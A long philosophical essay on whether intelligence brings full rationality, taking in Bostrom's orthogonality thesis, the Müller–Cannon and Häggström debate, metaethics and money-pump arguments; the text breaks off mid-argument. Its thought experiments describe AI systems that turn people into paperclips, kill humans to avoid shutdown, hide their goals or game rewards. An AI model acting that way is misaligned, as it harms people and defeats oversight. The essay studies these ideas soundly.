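# Whether intelligence and complete rationality can come apart, and what follows for predicting the goals of a very different mind

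## What is meant by intelligence, rationality and social embedding

Does a mind become fully rational as it becomes more intelligent, or can it be very good at solving problems and still have inconsistent preferences, senseless aims, or aims it never examines? If a mind can be highly intelligent without being fully rational, how well can anyone predict what it would want or judge sensible, especially if it is very unlike a human mind?

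Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists who work on these questions often use the same words for different things. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviewed six kinds of definition, including ones based on test scores, adaptation to an environment and the ability to predict, and found that none is widely accepted. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up three of the senses in use.

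### Intelligence

The most familiar sense of intelligence is a score on an IQ-type test. Alfred Binet built the first modern test in France in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. Later tests added pattern puzzles and spatial problems. The scorer compares a person's result with those of a reference group and places it on a bell curve with an average of 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ is therefore a standing relative to other people. This suits machines badly, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. A program with only routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might also earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else.

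Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, wanted a measure that would work for any system. They gathered definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts. After each action the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The formal version adds up performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

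Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. This weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations, a preference that many IQ items also test. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not yet a usable test.

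Intelligence in this sense depends heavily on breadth. Legg and Hutter remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Their measure does not describe what an agent would pursue if left to itself, because the environment provides the rewards and therefore the goal.

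The third sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build into it a view about which things are worth wanting. He needs a term without that view to state his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something wanted for its own sake). He also chose this sense because anyone trying to predict what a system will do needs to know how well it finds means to its ends, whether or not those ends deserve approval.

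### Rationality

Rationality has several layers, and a mind can meet the demands of one while failing another.

Epistemic rationality means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. The psychologists Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, also require the beliefs to be true. A story from Legg and Hutter shows the difference. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and the man moves on to the next. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes. The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. The player's belief fits all the evidence but is false, while someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive.

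Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's own ends, whatever those ends are. It overlaps with consistency, which philosophers call structural rationality. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe a person who intends to buy groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. An observer can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the shopping trip was a good idea.

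The best-known consistency requirement for preferences is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that satisfy this and a few related conditions are called coherent, and a single utility function can describe them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the person prefers.

The remaining question is whether a person's ends can themselves be irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that staking one's life savings on a horse race may involve no inconsistency, yet people still call it irrational because there are strong reasons against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the more extreme case of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who intends to press a button that he knows will start one. His beliefs, intentions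 and means all fit together. He ought to press the button if what a person ought to do depends only on that person's desires, but presumably not if it depends on what is actually worth pursuing.

Complete rationality means meeting all of these norms. How much this requires depends on that last dispute. Some philosophers use "rationality" only for coherence, and on their view the madman may already be completely rational.

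### When the answer follows from the definitions

Some definitions of intelligence and rationality settle in advance whether a mind can have one without the other. David Wechsler, whose IQ tests became the standard ones, defined intelligence as including the ability to "think rationally", which makes a highly intelligent mind that cannot think rationally close to a contradiction in terms. Keith Stanovich observes in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* that many definitions of intelligence mention good decision making, but the items on intelligence tests bear no resemblance to it. Whether people with high IQ scores decide more rationally is therefore a factual question that psychologists can answer by measurement.

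In Bostrom's sense of intelligence, an intelligent agent is instrumentally rational almost by definition, since both intelligence and instrumental rationality concern means to ends. But an agent can find the right means and still not take it, as when someone plans an early night and stays up. Bostrom allows that a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

An agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence maximises expected reward across all environments taken together, so a single standard governs all its choices. An agent scoring just below the maximum could occasionally choose inconsistently and still outscore nearly every other agent. The formula does not show whether inconsistency decreases as the score rises, or how fast.

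The definitions help least in judging whether a mind's goals are reasonable. Legg and Hutter take the goal from the environment and Bostrom leaves it open, so neither definition settles whether a highly intelligent mind can have unreasonable goals. If skill at prediction and planning does push a mind towards better goals, the explanation has to come from something other than the definition of intelligence.

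### Why prediction leans on rationality

People predict each other mostly by assuming that the other person is sensible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move. One way is to trace the electrical events inside the machine, which is possible in principle but not in practice. Another is to follow its program step by step, but the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining way is to work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it.

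Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, laid the method out in steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Reason from those beliefs and desires to the action that would best serve them, and expect that action.

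If a mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing anything about mouse brains, but we have to assume that the mouse is rational. If we assume only that it believes the cat is there and wants to avoid cats, and not that it tends to put the two together, we cannot rule out that it will walk up to the cat. Dennett advises starting with the assumption of perfect rationality and revising it downwards as the evidence requires.

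In chess, the method narrows the choice of moves without picking out a single one. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a weak player who watches Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster and tries to guess the next move. The spectator can only choose the move that looks best to them, so their guess would be the same whichever player was to move. Believing that Kasparov is the better player means expecting the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for him. The spectator can forecast this result without knowing the moves, because they know what Kasparov is trying to achieve and that he is good enough to achieve it.

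Now suppose the spectator does not know Kasparov's goal. Kasparov may have decided to lose as quickly as he can, or to march his king to the far corner of the board. His skill still drives the game towards a small set of endings, but the spectator does not know which set. If he is trying to lose, the better he is at getting what he wants, the more likely the forecast of a win is to be wrong.

With people and animals, this ignorance is rarely total. Dennett's list of basic human desires includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, all of which a predictor can assume. He argued that a visitor could make some predictions even about creatures on a distant planet, because evolved creatures tend to act in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Bostrom's reply, in effect, is that an artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake, nor about reputation or fairness.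 He suggests other grounds for prediction. The designers may have succeeded in giving the system a particular goal. A system copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives. And some intermediate aims, such as continuing to exist, help with almost any final goal, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever else it wants. This last kind of prediction becomes more reliable as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it depends on the agent noticing what would be useful.

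Uneven competence makes prediction harder still. Suppose a chess player opens brilliantly but, in certain endgames, overlooks a checkmate in one move. A spectator who is sure that this player wants to win still cannot predict the result without knowing where the weak spots are and whether the game will reach them. The player's goal is also harder to infer from the moves, since an odd move might be a blunder or might serve a purpose that nobody has thought of. Dennett noted that when a prediction fails, people first revise their guesses about what the other party knew or wanted, and question its rationality only later. With an unevenly competent player, this habit can lead them to invent a strange motive for a slip. Dennett thought that in some cases, such as people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want.

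An observer who knows an agent's goal and can assume it is competent may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments and always picks the one its internal model ranks higher. Suppose a hospital starts using it for patients on a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of how blood pressure and the disease interact fit everything observed so far, but they rank the two treatments in opposite orders for the new patients. The hospital cannot tell from past behaviour which model the system has.

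### Social embedding

Dennett uses a telephone call to show how well the intentional stance works. Mrs Gardner learns that the caller is coming home early with the boss for dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The example also shows how much she leaves unsaid, including that the caller should pay for the wine, that forty bottles would be too many, and that the boss should not hear how little it cost. The caller learned such things growing up, cares what the boss and Mrs Gardner think, and lives in a society where shops and courts enforce the rule about paying.

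Social embedding means the upbringing, relationships, reputation, institutions and shared practices through which a mind learns what is reasonable and is held to it. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) found that lay people use "rational" for the abstract pursuit of one's own preferences and "reasonable" for judgment that takes the social setting into account. The pattern appeared in people's own descriptions and in the language of news, soap operas and legal opinions. In experiments whose participants included North Americans and Pakistani bankers and street merchants, the two standards led people to different conclusions. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (2025) also reports that lay people distinguish the two, much as the philosopher John Rawls did. Both studies concern how people use and apply these ideas, and neither tested whether a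 mind has to live among others to acquire a sense of the reasonable.

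## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence brings full rationality

Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph that plots intelligence against final goals, on which nearly every point represents a possible mind. On this view, an observer who knows only that a mind is very capable can rule out almost none of the goals it might have. The observer could rule out many more if skill at prediction and planning pushed minds towards better goals.

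### The orthogonality thesis

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It plans so well that it finds ways to turn every available material, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom also imagines machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He thinks engineers would find it easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with anything like human values.

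The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and it does not imply that a paperclip maximiser is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis carefully. Training a system to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or be averse to power. If most possible goals would lead a capable agent to seek power, the developer should not be extremely confident, before releasing the system, that it will not seek power.

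In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that checking what it is takes twenty years each time would cripple any agent. Armstrong sets such cases aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

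His main argument starts from an idealised agent called AIXI, which collects about as much reward as any agent could, whatever the reward is for. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But suppose an agent like it wanted paperclips and tried to design a physically possible machine that would make as many as possible. If it could succeed, a capable paperclip maximiser is possible. Anyone who denies this has to hold that the ideal designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail too, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine.

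This argument is strong against the claim that some goals are impossible for a capable mind. It is weaker against a critic who accepts that such minds are possible but thinks that the usual ways of becoming intelligent lead to certain goals. Armstrong himself expects that real designers, with their particular methods, will aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. He also notes that scientists and mathematicians have included the humane (Darwin), the vindictive (Newton) and the murderous (Ted Kaczynski). These cases show that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, but the two could still be weakly linked.

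### Future Tuesdays and Hume

Bostrom uses a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that intelligence is not the same as full rationality. The man cares equally about how pleasant or painful every part of his future will be, except for future Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. He knows that the operation will hurt as much as on any other day, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as anyone would.

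Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could compare surgeons, book the appointment and arrange his affairs without making a mistake.

On Tuesday morning, however, the man will want to call the operation off, and he could have foreseen this on Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to plan now for desires they will only have later, so someone could argue that his planning is flawed. Still, at any one moment he can be as consistent as the madman who wants a nuclear war.

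A critic might accept all this and reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn what is truly worth wanting, and would then want it. David Hume's theory of motivation blocks this reply. Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without the help of some desire, so learning a moral truth would leave a mind's goals where they were. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could hold even so:

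1. Beliefs can motivate, but the agent has other desires that are strong enough to override them. A machine might feel some pull from the belief that killing is wrong and a much stronger pull towards paperclips.
2. Certain beliefs motivate whoever holds them, but a mind can be as intelligent as one likes without ever acquiring those beliefs.
3. Someone could build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs motivate would then not apply to it.

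Bostrom goes further and allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He suggests that an agent could still plan perfectly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them fully. He therefore grants that the paperclip maximiser may not be fully rational. His opponents have to show that an agent cannot be skilled at planning without that faculty.

### Why values might improve with intelligence

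Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument that reason itself requires some aims and forbids others, so a fully rational agent is also a moral one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if intelligence brings rationality and rationality brings morality, machines that design ever more intelligent successors will also design ever more moral ones. But people would lose some control, because a later machine might reject the values they had given earlier ones.

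This argument can fail at several steps. Intelligence may not bring rationality. Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality, in which case a mind could be good at planning without being rational in his sense. Intelligence might also change a mind's values without improving them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain. He accepted that engineers can build systems that keep goals and reasoning separate, at least on a small scale, but he did not think it obvious that human minds work this way or that this is a good way to build AI.

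Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive morality from agency alone. Gewirth argues that any agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim them as rights, and to be consistent it must grant the same rights to every other agent. The weak step is the move from needing these things to claiming a right to them. A paperclip maximiser needs freedom of action, but it can want that freedom without believing it has a right to it, so it can deny freedom to others without being inconsistent.

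Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts from how children become intelligent. Nothing in a baby's world matters more to her than the people in it, so she has to learn to predict them. To do this well, she must represent what they want and believe, even when it differs from her own wants and beliefs. She must also trust people before she has evidence that they are trustworthy, because otherwise she would never have the experiences that teach her whom to trust. By their second year, toddlers spontaneously try to help a stranger who is failing at a task. At three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it harmful or unfair.

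Railton infers that there may be a "root connection" between learning about the world and learning what matters ethically. If there is, nobody could remove ethical sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Part of his evidence is that research has found serious deficits in psychopaths, despite their reputation for cold brilliance, in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves.

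He allows that Machiavellian people, who take advantage of others, can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and succeed for a long time. But he argues that they exploit a community of people who share what they know, and that it takes more to build and sustain such a community than to exploit it. Self-driving cars that pool their data, for example, would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each used their data to gain an advantage over the others.

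This reply explains why a society of Machiavellians would learn slowly, but not why a single capable agent could not be Machiavellian. The evidence from psychopaths is also weaker than it seems, because one disorder may damage both foresight and concern for others even if neither depends on the other.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), objects that arguments like Railton's concern abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do without caring about the answer. Railton would probably reject this distinction, because he defines ethical sensitivity as both noticing ethically relevant considerations and responding to them appropriately. But his account of why a learner needs to model other people mainly supports the first part of that definition. The toddlers who help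 strangers show that in humans, concern for others usually develops alongside the ability to notice such considerations. If the same were true of machines, a superintelligence with bad goals would be possible but unlikely, and Dung accepts that this would undermine the case for worrying about one.

### Whether the argument for existential risk uses two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to what people do with the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity as two premises and a conclusion:

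1. Superintelligent AI may realistically arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, across virtually every domain. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's skill at finding means to ends. With the meanings written in, the argument reads:

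1. AI with superhuman general intelligence may realistically arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the second premise leaves open whether a general intelligence can have any goal. The obvious fix is to use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try each meaning. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a mind that surpasses people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

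If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat every human player without any information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's other weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who carries out an order as well as he can, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can reconsider the problem as the general does would not also consider whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

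Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and could decide to kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet they also suppose it could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program can consider anything that a person can, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, because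 it is not. The program can also consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the killing would leave the number of wins unchanged, the thought is false and a very intelligent program will reject it.

Häggström also considers four explanations that Müller and Cannon offer for why the program keeps pursuing its original goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, be able to but never do so, reflect but never revise the goal, or revise the goal but not act on the new one. He rejects the first because being unable to reflect contradicts superintelligence, and the last because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often such a program would reflect.

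His argument is about how an agent would revise its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer, so it keeps its goal.

An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches because switching will lead to more paperclips than refusing. Bostrom describes cases without threats. An agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store.

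The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind like this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He has since admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that minds can have fixed final goals, which is part of what the critics dispute.

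Dung similarly replies to Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence will probably be able to reconsider its goal but may have no motive to change it. He then has to explain why people change theirs. One possible explanation is that a person's only truly final goals are drives such as breathing and eating, which nobody revises. Another is that intelligence and goals are independent in machines but not in people. Neither is very satisfying, because hunger strikers put other aims above eating, and the second explanation concedes that the thesis may fail for humans, the only known general intelligences.

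So the replies show that if a general intelligence began with a single, fixed, bad goal, it could keep that goal forever. They give less reason to think it would begin that way.

### Whether a goal can stay fixed while understanding grows

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues against the idea of a fixed goal. He uses "the finality argument" for the reasoning by which the maximiser keeps its goal. Defenders of the argument say that people who reorient their lives only seem to be counterexamples, because human minds are a jumble of instincts and social influences and had no final goal to begin with. Totschnig thinks this is true of some people some of the time.

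He objects that an agent has to interpret its goal, and can do so only through its understanding of the world. Suppose the paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. It then has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if nobody can ever clip anything with it. If it decides that the wire is not a paperclip, it will not turn most of the universe into bent wire.

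More precise wording does not remove the problem. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and each of these terms depends on physical theory. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. Someone following those instructions today would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what the chemist would have wanted if he had known that phlogiston does not exist.

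This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict how a system that keeps learning will interpret its goal, but it is not a reason to expect the new interpretation to be better. For example, a machine could revise what it counts as a paperclip without evaluating whether paperclips are worth having.

Totschnig thinks a general intelligence would question its own goals. It would understand what goals are, and would therefore know that a goal deserves pursuit only if some value or principle supports it. It would adopt goals that fit the values it recognised and abandon the rest. In his view, this follows whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. He concludes that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but also cannot hope for a superhuman AI that stays under their control.

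A machine could understand that people justify their goals by appeal to values, yet have no motive to justify its own. People often keep satisfying a craving even when they see no good reason for it. Häggström compares the maximiser's single-mindedness to that of an addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates intelligence, the ability to find the best way to reach a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to question whether the goal is worth the effort. The opposing view is that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. One argument against this view is that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, but this will not persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis. The distinction is still useful to designers, because a system that never questions its goals may need a separate part that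 does. Such a part would be difficult to test because wisdom, unlike intelligence, has no benchmarks.

### Which steps depend on metaethics

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks whether there are moral facts, how anyone could know them, and whether knowing them would move a person to act. Häggström sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to make a machine moral:

- There are objective moral facts (moral realism).
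- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (he calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. He says that if it is true, most of his account of the stubborn paperclip maximiser fails.

Philosophers have not settled these questions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent opposed it. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so probably fewer people hold both views than one would expect from the separate figures.

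Many internalists also hold only a weak version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung argues that even the strong version, on which sincere moral judgements always motivate, gives no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give flawless moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they deny that such a professor sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong. They would likewise deny that a machine that announces that killing is wrong, and then kills everyone, has made a genuine moral judgement, but their view does not rule out such a machine.

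A machine incapable of genuine moral judgement may not count as superintelligent, since people surpass it in one domain, but how we use the word does not affect how well the machine plans.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about moral realism. It argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. It also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. But an agent that can break a moral law can presumably do so knowingly, so knowledge alone would not guarantee good behaviour.

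*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that superintelligent systems will probably surpass people in moral reasoning, intention and reflection. People reason with biases, give in to temptation and examine their own commitments only occasionally. A machine without these weaknesses would carry out its moral intentions more reliably, provided it had any.

Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that followed that morality would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure.

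Several of the arguments do not depend on metaethics. Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity is a point about logic, Totschnig's point about interpretation applies to any goal, and psychologists can investigate Railton's claim about learning. But what happens once a mind reflects on its goals does depend on metaethics. Müller and Cannon expect a general intelligence to discard a bad goal, which requires that some goals really are better than others. They note that a defender of the risk argument could deny this, but think the defender should then say so openly. Häggström expects the machine to keep its goal, which requires that it could not discover any moral fact that would lead it to change that goal.

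Häggström credits Armstrong with an intermediate position, on which an agent's goal might change as it reflects but eventually settle on one of a limited number of final goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, the agent could settle on almost any goal, whereas under the Tall Order it could settle only on the one that morality prescribes. If the intermediate position is right, a forecaster would need to know the agent's initial goal, and designers would have to give it an initial goal close to a good final one.

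### Minds that learn values together with facts

Intelligence could also constrain goals for reasons unrelated to moral facts. Dung says that to refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that a mind needs particular goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Heylighen (2026) attempts something close to this for large language models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

He begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including rust, lightning and software bugs, along with every remedy for each and how the remedies might interfere with one another. No computer could finish the task. Living things escape the problem because evolution has given them many overlapping preferences that rule out most options in advance. For example,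 an animal spits out a bitter berry without estimating its chances of being poisoned.

Heylighen argues that language models acquire a similar filter from human writing, which contains people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will produce a plan involving machinery and materials. The plan will not include feeding people into the factory, because hardly anything in the model's training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

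The frame problem shows that no mind can work by checking every option against a single goal, but it doesn't follow that the filter that narrows the options must contain human ethics. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level also ignore nearly all possible lines of play, and they have learned what to ignore from what wins at Go.

Heylighen's account also best fits a model that has only learned to predict text. Dung points out that developers train commercial models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Skill and goal look independent in this kind of training, since engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at getting it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever to collect points instead of playing the game as their designers intended.

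Dung leaves open whether this independence extends to broad abilities. Perhaps only some rewards can produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks, even if almost any reward could train a superb game player. If so, an observer could infer something about a system's goals from how broad its abilities are.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more modest argument based on language models. Some disaster scenarios assume a machine that understands morality and instructions so poorly that it exploits any mistake in how people state its goal. Language models understand morality well and are much less prone to this, which is a good reason to expect fewer crude misunderstandings. It is less reassuring about a system that understands its instructions but has other goals, and the paper acknowledges that such a system might have reason to hide those goals.

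Heylighen also denies that inconsistent preferences are a defect. People eat without restraint when they are hungry but remember their diet when they are less hungry, and they put themselves first in some situations and other people first in others. He thinks that competing preferences keep any one from being taken to extremes, and that they let an animal change course at once when it hears a twig crack. Language models' answers to different prompts also seem to imply inconsistent values, and he thinks this is part of what makes the models adaptable. If he is right, greater intelligence need not make a mind more consistent, and the paperclip maximiser, with its one unchanging goal, is a poor guide to what most intelligent minds would be like.

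## Mathematical results on whether capable agents must choose consistently

Heylighen's view that a capable mind can tolerate competing preferences conflicts with a well-known argument in AI safety. According to that argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it values. A sufficiently capable agent would stop these losses, and once it had stopped them all, it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

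The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and someone assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8 whatever the weather, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. An agent counts as a maximiser if it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, whether or not it does the calculation.

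In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economics. He argued for this with a theorem and a story about losing money.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit the expected-utility pattern if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

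- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

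A person who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, in return for an extra dollar violates continuity.

Economists call this kind of result a representation theorem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that such theorems show that every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, and that for every agent that satisfies them, there is a utility function that accounts for all its choices. But the theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The story about losing money is supposed to provide one.

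### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar to swap. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and another dollar, and finally A for B and a third dollar. The agent accepts both trades and has A again, but it has lost three dollars, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

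Circular preferences can cause a loss even without a trader. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better.

Inconsistent beliefs can cost money in a similar way. Someone who thinks that rain is 60 per cent likely, and that no rain is also 60 per cent likely, would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay back one dollar whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

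The simple money pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that all three offers are coming and that trading ends as soon as it refuses one. It can see that if it holds B, it will pay to get A. So when the trader offers B in exchange for C, the agent is really choosing between keeping C and ending up with A, and it prefers C. It therefore accepts the first trade and refuses the second, having paid one dollar for something it prefers to what it had.

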